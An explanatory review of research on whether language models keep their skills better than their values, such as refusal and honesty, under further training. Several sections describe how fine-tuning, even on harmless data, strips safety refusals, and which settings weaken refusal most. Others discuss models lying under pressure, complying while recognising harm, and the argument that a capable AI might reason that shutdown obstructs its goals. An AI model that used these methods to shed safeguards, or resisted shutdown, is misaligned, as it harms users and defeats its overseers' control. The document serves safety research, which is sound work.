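# Do capabilities outlast values when AI models are trained further?

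## What it means for a skill or a value to persist

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set through training. A finished model has skills, such as solving equations, writing code and recalling facts. It also has values, which here means only observable habits. For example, it tends to refuse to help with a poisoning, to avoid stating things it has reason to think are false, and to keep to a certain character.

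Training often continues after a model has learned a given skill or value, and any later change to the weights counts as further training for that skill or value. For example, a hospital may adapt a chatbot to its own records, or the original developer may train the model again to improve its coding. Further training can damage what the model learned earlier, and researchers call severe damage catastrophic forgetting. A common worry is that values are damaged more than skills, so that a model still knows chemistry but is no longer reluctant to help a poisoner. Testing this takes some care, because the answer depends on how one defines a skill, a value and a loss.

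### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous stage produced. The first stage, pretraining, takes most of the computing power. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The largest of the six open models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and its developers credit this stage with most of the model's knowledge. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is generally not yet suited to practical applications, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

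Midtraining continues with fewer and more carefully chosen documents, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked instructions. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. Here it means training on documents between the main pretraining run and the training that makes a model an assistant. The amount of midtraining varies a good deal. The largest K2-Horizon model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth as many as in its pretraining. The smaller of the two models that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe in *Olmo 3* (2025), with 7 billion weights, was midtrained on 100 billion tokens, under two per cent of the 5.9 trillion used in its pretraining.

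All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of texts or conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with good answers and train it to produce similar answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RL therefore depends on what the model can already do, since it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from 2026).

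The order of these stages varies. The Olmo developers ran supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then RL. The K2 developers used RL to train five specialist copies of their largest model, merged the copies into one, and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

### Where skills and values come from

Models learn most factual knowledge early in training. After pretraining, the 7-billion-weight Olmo model scored 62.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and midtraining added fewer than five points. Mathematical skill develops later. The same model's composite mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining. Post-training then taught one version to reason at length before answering, and that version solved 94.4% of the problems in MATH, a standard mathematics test, after supervised fine-tuning alone.

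Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested copies of the 7-billion-weight Olmo model saved at successive stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave an unsafe answer 39.0% of the time. The ordinary chat version did so 3.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% after preference training and RL. The developers did not need much safety data. In the fine-tuning set for the sister version that reasons at length, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts (4%) came from safety datasets.

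However, the training stages overlap in what they teach. Preference training was first used mainly to align models with human preferences, but Ettinger and colleagues used it to improve reasoning, by pairing a strong model's answers with those of a much weaker one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes RL as a way both to align models with human values and to improve skills such as mathematics. Values can also keep changing after fine-tuning. On the Olmo developers' own safety tests, their 32-billion-weight reasoning model scored 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 83.6 after their longest RL run. As a rough rule, though, a model learns a skill from billions or trillions of tokens and a value from tens of thousands of examples near the end of training.

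### Capability and value

A capability is what a model can do, whether or not it does so in a given case. A value is a trained tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest or showing a character trait. The term doesn't imply that the model cares about anything. Testers can measure a value by putting the model in a situation and recording what it does.

The words "when it tries" matter because an ordinary test score is a poor measure of the limits of a model's ability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, which is whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. If the chance of success in one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose further training cuts a model's success rate on a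 problem from one in two to one in twenty. Its accuracy has fallen, but it can still solve the problem, with a 92% chance of doing so at least once in fifty attempts.

Several researchers use the word "propensity" for the value side of this distinction. *PropensityBench* (2025) contrasts what models can do with what they would do if given dangerous tools, and finds that general capability is largely unrelated to safe conduct under pressure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures both capabilities and propensities within one mathematical framework. It extends item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. The propensities it measures include risk aversion, introversion and the tendency to make claims beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities,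 differences in these propensities produced predictable differences in performance. A value can therefore affect a skill score, which is one reason to measure the two separately.

Honesty is a hard case because a model has to know the truth before it can tell it or hide it. Further training that erased facts would make a model say more false things without making it any more inclined to deceive. To address this problem, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when a prompt presses it to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one group of the test's prompts supplies the relevant facts. Those prompts are especially useful for studying persistence, since a model cannot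 fail them by having forgotten the facts during further training.

Refusal similarly depends on recognising harm. In a small experiment on a medical model, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) looked for internal signs of concern while the model was still reading a request. These signs appeared for 11 of the 14 harmful requests that the model went on to refuse and for none of 20 harmless ones. They also appeared for all six harmful requests that it complied with, so in those cases the model recognised the harm but did not refuse. Signs of refusal emerged only once the model began to write.

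The link between a skill and a value may also differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models and found that refusal drew on an internal representation of harm in two of them, though it had causal evidence for only one. In the third, refusal drew on broader moral content, and the fourth was unclear. When a model stops refusing after further training, it may have lost a skill (spotting the danger) or a disposition (declining to help), and the refusal rate alone cannot show which. Some testers now score the two separately. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that read images as well as text, uses one judge to assess whether the response showed awareness of the specific hazard and another to assess whether it withheld the help.

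### Measuring what remains

Comparing a skill with a value requires a common scale. Raw points will not do: a fall of ten points means one thing for a model that had gained twelve and another for a model that had gained sixty. Retention is the share of a learned gain that remains after further training:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{floor}}{\text{score before} - \text{floor}}$$

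"Before" and "after" refer to the further training. The floor is the baseline for measuring the gain, such as the score of the base model or of random guessing. A retention of 1 means the whole gain survived, and 0 means the score is back at the floor.

The choice of floor can decide the result. In an invented example, a model refuses 95% of harmful requests before further training and 60% after it, while its mathematics score falls from 80% to 76%.

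| Behaviour (invented figures) | Before | After | Floor | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95% | 60% | 20% (base model) | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 80% | 76% | 20% (guessing among five options) | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | 80% | 76% | 70% (base model) | 0.60 |

The model kept 93% of its mathematical skill and 53% of its value if the floor for mathematics is guessing, but 60% and 53% if the floor for both is the base model. Only the floor differs between the two calculations. Measuring from the guessing floor of 20% includes everything the model ever learned about mathematics, most of which dates from pretraining in this example. Measuring from the base model's 70% isolates the ten points that post-training added, four of which were later lost. The large gap in the first calculation came from comparing a skill learned early with a value learned late.

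Both calculations are useful. Anyone predicting what a chatbot will be like after a hospital fine-tunes it needs to consider the whole skill and the whole value, including the skill's early start. Finding out whether values are fragile because they are values requires comparing them with skills of the same age, ideally ones the model learned at the same stage from a similar amount of data.

The published Olmo figures allow a rough comparison of that kind. After midtraining, the developers trained both base models on long documents, and some of the new mathematics went. If the score at the end of pretraining is the floor, the smaller model retained 0.85 of its midtraining gain in mathematics and the larger one 0.61. For refusal, take the base model as the floor and ask how much of the gain from supervised fine-tuning was left after preference training and RL. Across the two versions and two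 sets of harmful requests that Latif and colleagues tested, the answer runs from 0.84 to 1.04. (A figure above 1 means that the later training added to the gain.)

In these results, the late-learned skill held up no better than the late-learned value. But the results come from different kinds of further training, and in both the developers included material like that used earlier. The long-document stage mixed in midtraining data, and the preference data for the reasoning version included nearly 12,000 safety prompts. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes may not include such material.

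Retention is less reliable when the original gain is small, because ordinary noise can then change it substantially. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on GPQA, a hard science test, vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the original gain was ten points, that much noise moves retention by 0.15. The floor, which is the base model's score, can also be hard to interpret. Latif and colleagues' judge counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives substantive help, so a base model that rambles uselessly in reply to a harmful request scores as safe. Part of the base model's 61% safe rate may therefore reflect incompetence. Training can also push a model's score below the floor. When the Olmo developers applied RL for general tasks directly to the base model, with no safety fine-tuning first, the resulting model gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time, compared with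 39.0% for the base model.

### Lost, unexpressed or replaced

A low retention figure establishes that behaviour changed. It leaves open what happened to the value, and there are at least three possibilities.

The value may be lost, meaning the weights no longer hold anything that would produce the behaviour. Developers would then have to teach it again from the beginning.

A skill or value that seems lost may instead be present but no longer expressed. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model with a thinking mode that users can switch on and off. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size. In the model with 1.7 billion weights, the rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The weights were the same in both modes, so the model had forgotten nothing. Since a change of mode alone can raise the rate of unsafe answers by nine points, a similar rise after fine-tuning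 is weak evidence that the model has lost anything. Stronger evidence comes from trying to bring the behaviour back, for example with a different prompt, or with brief retraining to see whether it returns faster than a model would learn it from scratch.

Alternatively, another value may have replaced the original one, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example produces broadly bad behaviour. Suppose an honest model gets 95% of a set of true-or-false questions right under pressure to lie. A model that had become indifferent to the truth would score about 50%. A model that still knew the answers but had become inclined to deceive might score 10%. With a floor of 50%, its retention would be −0.89, and forgetting alone would not push it below zero. Replacement can be harder to detect in other cases. A model that stops refusing because it has become more eager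 to please can have the same refusal rate as one that has come to favour harm, and only tests of their other behaviour would tell them apart.

The same questions arise for skills, as the arithmetic of repeated attempts showed, but testers often treat skills and values differently. They tend to give a model room to reason and several tries when testing a skill, but to score a value on the model's first response to a plain request. This kind of comparison will find hidden skills more easily than hidden values, regardless of what the weights contain.

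### The dispute over generalization

The idea that an AI system's skills might persist where its values do not is older than most of the experiments on it. Much of the interest in it comes from Nate Soares's argument about future AI systems in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). In this literature, alignment is the extent to which a system's aims match those its developers intended. Soares expects that some system will eventually become competent far outside the conditions of its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will not carry over. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn".

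Soares's reason is that competence has something like an "attractor well". Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons rest on a common logical structure, as sums about apples and sums about sheep rest on arithmetic. A system could use its competence for many different aims, and nothing comparable pulls it towards the ones people prefer. Growing competence would even work against trained restraints, since a system that reasons well about almost any goal can work out that being shut down would get in the way. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction and produced creatures with appetites that served it. Once those creatures could reason, they kept the appetites but invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

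Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, takes the opposite view, mainly because he thinks judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and most people can tell whether an outcome would be good long before they can bring it about. Millidge adds that the models that score answers during RL are often small additions to a much larger system, and that language models learn a fair amount about human values from ordinary text. He also argues that a system unsure whether something is good can do fairly well by assuming it is bad, but that no such simple rule exists for acting competently under uncertainty. He concedes that a system that optimizes directly against its judge may find cases the judge gets wrong.

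Much of this evidence concerns the ability to recognise good and bad outcomes, which is a capability by the definitions above. Soares had already written that a model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way about how hard alignment will be. Millidge may well be right that moral judgement generalizes easily, but that would not show whether the judgement governs what a system does.

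Quintin Pope criticized the evolutionary analogy in a 2023 essay. According to Steven Byrnes (2025) in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Pope holds that humans advanced far beyond other animals because they could pass on ideas in bulk, and that language models won't make a comparable jump because they already learn from those ideas. Byrnes replies that passing on ideas is only part of the explanation, since people also select the ideas that make sense and keep building on them. He thought released AI systems did not yet do this on their own to any significant degree.

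Byrnes, who leans pessimistic, then traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise a system. The optimists have a case if people stay involved at each step, because they can then say what they want about each new option as it arises. For example, Byrnes opposes making a super-plague even though he does not know how to make one. If a system works alone for long periods and keeps finding options nobody foresaw, experiments will correct its mistakes about the world, but nothing will correct its aims in the same way.

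All four are arguing about generalization, which is how a system behaves in situations unlike those of its training. Persistence is about how a system behaves after its weights have changed, even in familiar situations. A model could refuse harmful requests in every language and disguise that testers devise, yet stop refusing after an afternoon of fine-tuning. Another might refuse only in English but continue to do so through months of further training. Evidence about generalization therefore does not settle whether a behavior will persist. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about well-behaved AI fade as the tests become less like the training material. Whether those effects persist through further training needs a separate test.

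Both questions would apply at once to the kind of system that worries Byrnes most, one that keeps revising its own permanent store of knowledge as it works. Its situation and its weights could change together, and its values would have to persist through both changes.

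## Skills and default behaviours measured together after further training

Most studies of forgetting test either skills or values. Comparing one study's mathematics scores with another's refusal rates proves little, because the studies use different models and different further training. The closest thing to a direct comparison is an audit that runs the same models through many tests before and after the same training.

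*Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Chen-An Li and Hung-Yi Lee, 2024) was an early study of aligned models trained further on plain documents. According to a summary in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), the models' skills and alignment both deteriorated, and the form of their output changed. Later audits measured how large these losses were.

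### Drift in knowledge and in default behaviour

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit. It sorts 28 existing tests into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and robustness (whether its skills hold up when a question is reworded, moved to a neighbouring topic or asked in another language). WILL covers what a model does by default: whether it answers or refuses, how much relevant information it gives, and how long and heavily formatted its answers are. HOW covers reliable execution, such as following instructions, calling software tools correctly and keeping commitments across a conversation.

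CAN and WILL correspond only roughly to capability and value. Most of WILL is style, and few people would worry if a model stopped using bullet points.

The audit covers seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights. Thede and colleagues trained each one further for legal or medical work in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that holds the model close to a frozen copy of its original self, on 126,000 examples. They also tried DPO after fine-tuning. They report every result as a percentage change from the original model's score. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal data, the family averages included these:

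| Change after legal fine-tuning (%) | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | stable | −4.3 | −11.3 |
| Skill in other languages | large loss | −29.4 | little change |
| Instruction following | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
| Coverage of relevant information | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of formatting | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |

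For Llama and Gemma, answer length drifted between three and eight times as much as knowledge did. However, Llama's loss of skill in other languages was among the largest losses in the table. Ordinary tests can miss such a loss entirely. After legal training, for example, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test (+0.4%) and on following instructions (+0.7%), but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

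The percentages also measure different things, so a 39% cut in answer length is not obviously a bigger change than an 11% cut in correct answers. Every fine-tuning example shows the model how long an answer should be, so a model that starts writing short answers may have learned to do so from the examples rather than forgotten its earlier behaviour. Thede and colleagues make a similar point, noting that a law firm might prefer the shorter answers.

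Refusal of harmful requests is the part of WILL most relevant to this question. After DPO, the score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 1.1% in the Qwen models and 7.1% in the Llama models. The Llama models' reasoning fell by only 1.2%, so this value faded more than that skill. But multilingual skill fell by about 9% under DPO, more than refusal did in either family.

In another test, the models refused more often after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers took a long passage followed by a question and cut off the question. Gemma's rate of attempting a response instead of refusing fell by 54.9%, and Llama's by 17.5%. Further training can therefore weaken refusals that developers want while also increasing unwanted ones.

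Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.7% on average, compared with 2.7% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), when the amount of data, the mix of topics and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) were matched. DPO also reversed some of the losses when it followed supervised fine-tuning. It cut Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%, and turned a 14.1% loss in coverage into a 4.8% gain.

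A change in default behaviour can also lower skill scores. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned chat models on new facts, and the models' scores for instruction following, reasoning and coding fell by 35 points on average. The fine-tuned models' answers were at most half as long as before, and the more an answer's length differed from the original model's, the more often it failed. Many models work through a problem in writing, so a model that now gives short answers may fail problems it could still solve with a longer answer.

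Shi and colleagues' proposed remedy supports this reading. They had the original model answer a set of general instructions once, then kept the model close to those answers while it learned the new facts. Across three model families and two subject areas, the average decline on five general tests shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the facts just as well. The correlation with length shows that a fall in a skill score may begin with a change in behaviour, but it doesn't prove that shorter answers caused the failures, since keeping a model close to its old answers preserves more than their length.

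### Forgetting counted question by question

A model's average score can stay level even when the model forgets a good deal. Harmon and colleagues object to averages because facts are not interchangeable. Remembering one American president, for example, does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after training, counting a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as a gain.

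Multiple-choice tests complicate the count, because a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one looks like forgetting. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among *k* options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. If *a* is its accuracy, lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all questions. Multiplying that share, taken before training, by the share of wrong answers after training gives the forgetting to expect from luck alone. Subtracting it from the observed share *F* leaves the corrected figure:

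$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\; 0\right)$$

In an invented test of 1,000 four-option questions, a model gets 700 right both before and after further training. The average is unchanged, but 100 answers have gone from right to wrong and another 100 from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is therefore 10%, of which luck accounts for 3 percentage points, leaving 7%. Before the training, the model actually knew only 60% of the answers (the other 10% were lucky guesses), so it has lost nearly an eighth of what it knew.

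When developers turned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model into a chat model, the share of questions it truly knew rose slightly, from 69.7% to 71.3%, but it lost the answers to 8.0% of the questions and gained the answers to 8.9%. In mathematics it gained 17.8% and lost 6.2%, while in one category of general knowledge it gained 5.1% and lost 23.4%.

The correction does not remove all noise. Harmon and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so the same model could answer a question differently on two occasions. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that RL training seems to have left almost unchanged, still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gain, which suggests how large this effect is. Weaker models probably change their answers more often.

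Harmon and colleagues mostly found low to moderate forgetting across nearly 30 pairings of models and training methods. This surprised them, because research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, had repeatedly reported severe losses. They did not test why the results differ, but several of their findings are relevant to that question.

The breadth of the training data is one likely reason. OpenThinker3, a reasoning model trained on a broad mix of subjects, forgot 8.4% of the questions. A model of the same size trained more narrowly on code reasoning forgot 17.7%. The worst case was OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama, which forgot 28.8% of the questions, out of a possible maximum of 54.5%. Commercial pipelines tend to mix many kinds of data, while continual-learning experiments often train on one narrow task at a time.

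How testers put the questions also affects how much forgetting they measure. Coding models seemed to forget a great deal when Harmon and colleagues questioned them as if they were chat models, partly because the models put their answers inside code. Much of the forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. Similarly, some of the narrow code-reasoning models did not answer with a letter when the options were numbers. An automatic marker counts both kinds of formatting error as lost knowledge.

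The learning rate may be a further reason. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that higher rates can improve performance on a new task but cause substantial losses in older skills. A developer about to release a general-purpose model has more reason to look for a rate that preserves those skills than an experimenter who wants to observe forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues also have a safety and truthfulness category, with multiple-choice questions on moral scenarios, business ethics, legal principles, common misconceptions and safety. Dividing the knowledge each model forgot by the knowledge it had before further training gives OpenMath2 a forgetting rate of 54% in this category and 53% across all categories. For the 7-billion-weight code-reasoning model, both rates are 28%. In all twelve models with a safety score, the two rates differ by at most four percentage points.

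These questions test only what a model knows. The results suggest that moral and safety knowledge fades at about the same rate as other knowledge, but they don't show how the model's behaviour changes.

### Skills learned late

When a skill was learned seems to matter a good deal. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four chat models on 5,000 invented news articles and tested seven older skills. They also tested the base models to see which skills post-training had improved. Instruction-following, mathematics and coding had improved most, and training on the articles damaged these skills most. Science questions and reasoning about short mysteries, which post-training had barely changed, mostly held steady. The correlation between a skill's gain in post-training and its later loss was about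 0.9.

Their scores make it possible to calculate retention with the base model as the floor:

| Retention after training on news articles | Instruction following | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

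These losses involve skills, not values, and some are severe. The larger Qwen2.5 model ended up slightly worse at mathematics than its base model. Models learn to refuse at about the same late stage as they learn these skills, so it would not be unusual for a refusal score to keep 0.6 of its gain after similar training. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test refusal or honesty.

They interpret the pattern as a return towards the base model. One piece of evidence is that Qwen3's post-training had lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 56.5 to 47.4, and training on the news articles raised it to 53.9. One exception is a difficult knowledge test, where post-training had also lowered Qwen3's score but training on the news articles lowered it further.

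The size of these losses depends heavily on the training settings. The results in the table come from runs at the learning rate that taught the models the most new facts. When Padmanabhan and colleagues chose a rate that also protected older skills, the larger Qwen2.5 model lost 4.6 points in mathematics instead of 25.4, but it scored 4.6 points lower on the test of new facts. Anyone comparing a value in one study with a skill in another could easily mistake a difference in learning rate for a difference between values and skills.

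Individual facts added late are also fragile. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly to insert or correct a particular fact. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning of all the weights reduced the success of such edits by 38% on average. Two methods that train only a small set of added weights reduced edit success by 29% and 30%.

Even skills learned late in training vary widely in how well they persist. *ACLArena* (2026) followed a model as it learned mathematics, searching for information and online retail work in successive stages. Its search score fell from 45.2 to 14.6 once retail training began, then recovered to 33.5 by the end of the final stage. Its mathematics score fell from 25.8 to 23.3 during search training and to 6.0 during retail training, then recovered only to 10.2. Its score on a test of retail work fell from 34.0 to 29.6. A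 study that measured only one skill could therefore conclude that skills are very fragile or very durable, depending on whether it chose search or retail work.

### When the score collapses but the knowledge stays

Search skill partly recovered, which raises the question of how much of it had been lost. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish lost knowledge from a lost ability to use it. The facts were about invented people, so the model could not have learned them anywhere else.

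They first trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, covering details such as their birthdays, universities and employers. Then they fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it to produce facts it had already learned when asked, but no new facts. Finally, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of that final stage, then rose to about 20% by the end. The stage lasted tens of thousands of steps, and Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that so much knowledge could be lost in the first 150.

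To check, they took copies of the model saved at different points, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts in the test half would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the final copy still scored 96%. This test was also stricter than the one that showed the earlier fall in accuracy, because it required the whole answer to match and not just the first token.

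Zheng and colleagues conclude that performance on a task depends on the model's underlying knowledge and on "task alignment", their term for the model's ability to apply that knowledge to the task. (The term has nothing to do with human values.) They believe the early steps of the new training disrupted task alignment but left the knowledge largely in place.

The changes in the model's weights gave some support to the idea that the new training was at first undoing the old. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question-answering training had. Later steps changed them in different directions, especially in the layers closest to the input. When the researchers froze those layers, the model kept 44% accuracy on the old questions instead of 11%. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions worked better, keeping accuracy at 77%.

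Other experiments have found the same gap between a score and what lies behind it:

- *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that left out some of the rules. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.
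- In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), models stopped performing a trained skill on plain requests within 6 to 18 steps of further training. At step 126, a cue identifying the right skill still brought success rates of 37% to 83%, depending on the model and the training method.
- *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that lost mathematical skill returned after brief training on chat responses that had nothing to do with mathematics.

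Zheng and colleagues apply the same reading to a behaviour tied to values, refusal, because ten examples of refusing were enough to bring back a chat model's refusals after fine-tuning had removed them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about birthdays. Practice at refusing one harmful request also trains a model to refuse others, so the ten examples may have taught the behaviour afresh. A fair control would measure how fast a base model that had never learned to refuse picks it up from the same ten examples.

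### The missing matched experiment

None of these audits compares a skill with a value that a model learned by the same method, at the same stage and from similar amounts of data. A brief search found no such experiment on a full-size language model, but did find one on a toy transformer with one skill and one refusal behaviour.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) comes closest to measuring both together. It tested concern for animals in an 8-billion-parameter model that had acquired this value during midtraining and then went through different kinds of post-training. Training for general helpfulness weakened the value significantly, while training on code preserved it. The paper suggests that values learned in midtraining are more durable than the incidental reasoning gains from specialized post-training, contrary to the usual worry that capabilities outlast values.

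However, the model learned the value in midtraining and its reasoning improved in a later stage, so the value may have lasted better because of when and how the model learned it. The comparison between helpfulness training and code training is easier to interpret, because the value was the same in both cases and only the later training differed.

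## Fine-tuning experiments on refusal

Refusal is easier to test than concern for animals, since a tester needs only a list of harmful requests and a way to judge the replies. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The name is slightly misleading here, because in most of these experiments nobody attacks the model, and its refusal weakens after training on harmless data.

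### The first warnings

Later work on the problem generally starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers calculated the share that received a 5.

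Training on a small number of harmful examples removed most refusals in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Harmless data had a weaker but clear effect. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of replies rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively. The instructions that accompanied each request were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the change.

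Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or might be learning to help with everything because it always helps in the fine-tuning examples. They also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally weakened refusal more. Refusal consistently weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests, so even a single value can persist better in some areas than in others.

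### Refusal beside older skills

Harmfulness ratings alone can't show whether refusal is more fragile than a skill. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both refusal and skills in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They fine-tuned all the weights on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, with five passes through the data, which comes to only 25 updates for the smaller set. They measured refusal on the harmful requests from the 2023 study, and existing skills on three standard tests: MMLU, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and ARC-Easy (school science).

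The table also gives retention, calculated from their scores. The floor for each skill is random guessing, and the floor for refusal is complying with every harmful request.

| Test | Before (%) | After 100 (%) | After 5,000 (%) | Retention, 100 | Retention, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: attack success | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Llama: MMLU | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
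| Llama: BoolQ | 83.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama: ARC-Easy | 82.2 | 70.4 | 55.4 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Qwen: attack success | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Qwen: MMLU | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Qwen: BoolQ | 85.9 | 85.2 | 77.5 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Qwen: ARC-Easy | 81.7 | 74.5 | 66.3 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

After 100 examples, both models had lost far more of their refusal than of any skill, which is some of the clearest evidence that a value can fade first. After 5,000 examples, refusal had hardly changed further, but the skills had continued to fall. Llama had by then lost more of the skill measured by MMLU than of its refusal, with a score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

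These settings were harsh, with a learning rate two and a half times the one recommended for Llama 2, which Qi and colleagues had used for their single pass. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, 100 examples did not weaken refusal in either model. After 5,000, Llama's attack success rate had reached 44.8% while its MMLU score had fallen by only three points, so it kept 0.59 of its refusal and 0.92 of its MMLU score. Qwen's attack success rate rose only to 9.1%, and it kept 0.98 of its refusal and 0.95 of its MMLU score. The same data therefore produced a large gap between skill and value retention in Llama but almost none in Qwen.

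### Extra refusal training

These comparisons are between a value learned late in training and skills learned mostly in pretraining. To narrow the difference, Guo and colleagues first gave some copies of each model extra refusal training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples. All of these copies started with an attack success rate of 0%, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised it to between 60% and 86%. The extra training gave little lasting protection. Llama's final rate was higher with 256 extra examples (85.7%) than with none (75.4%), and lower with about 10,000 (59.6%). Qwen's final rate was higher with either amount than with none.

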